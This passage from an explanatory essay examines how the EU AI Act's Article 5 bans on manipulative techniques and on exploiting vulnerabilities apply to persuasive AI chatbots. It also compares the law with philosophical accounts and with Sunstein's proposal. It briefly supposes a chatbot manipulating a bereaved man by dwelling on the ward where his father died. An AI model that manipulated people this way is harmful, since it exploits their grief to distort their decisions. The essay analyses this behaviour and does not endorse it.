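The EU's AI Act would probably not prohibit the bookselling chatbot, because a disappointing novel does so little harm. Two of the bans in Article 5 are relevant to persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

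The EU AI Act distinguishes manipulative techniques from the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but this distinction doesn't match the one between persuasion by technique and persuasion by reasoning about the listener. A lender that sends the same misleading loan offer to everyone in debt may be exploiting a vulnerability without knowing anything else about the recipients. A chatbot that dwells on the hospital ward where a man's father died exploits information about him in particular, but a regulator might have to treat this as a manipulative technique because bereavement is not among the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b).

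The law also differs from the philosophers' accounts. Noggle's and Klenk's both depend on what the manipulator believes or cares about, which is hard to establish for a language model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without intent to manipulate. But the ban has a harm threshold, so it leaves out manipulation that does little damage, however disrespectful. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold in their experiments, partly because deliberately causing participants serious harm would be unethical.

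The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines are well over 100 pages long (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). They are meant to help regulators apply the Act consistently across the EU, but they are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025).

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, supports a moral right not to be manipulated but would start the legal right with the most egregious practices. He argues that a law against manipulation in general risks being too vague and forbidding too much. Courts enforcing such a law would have to decide, for example, whether a salesman may describe his favourite book at greater length than the others.
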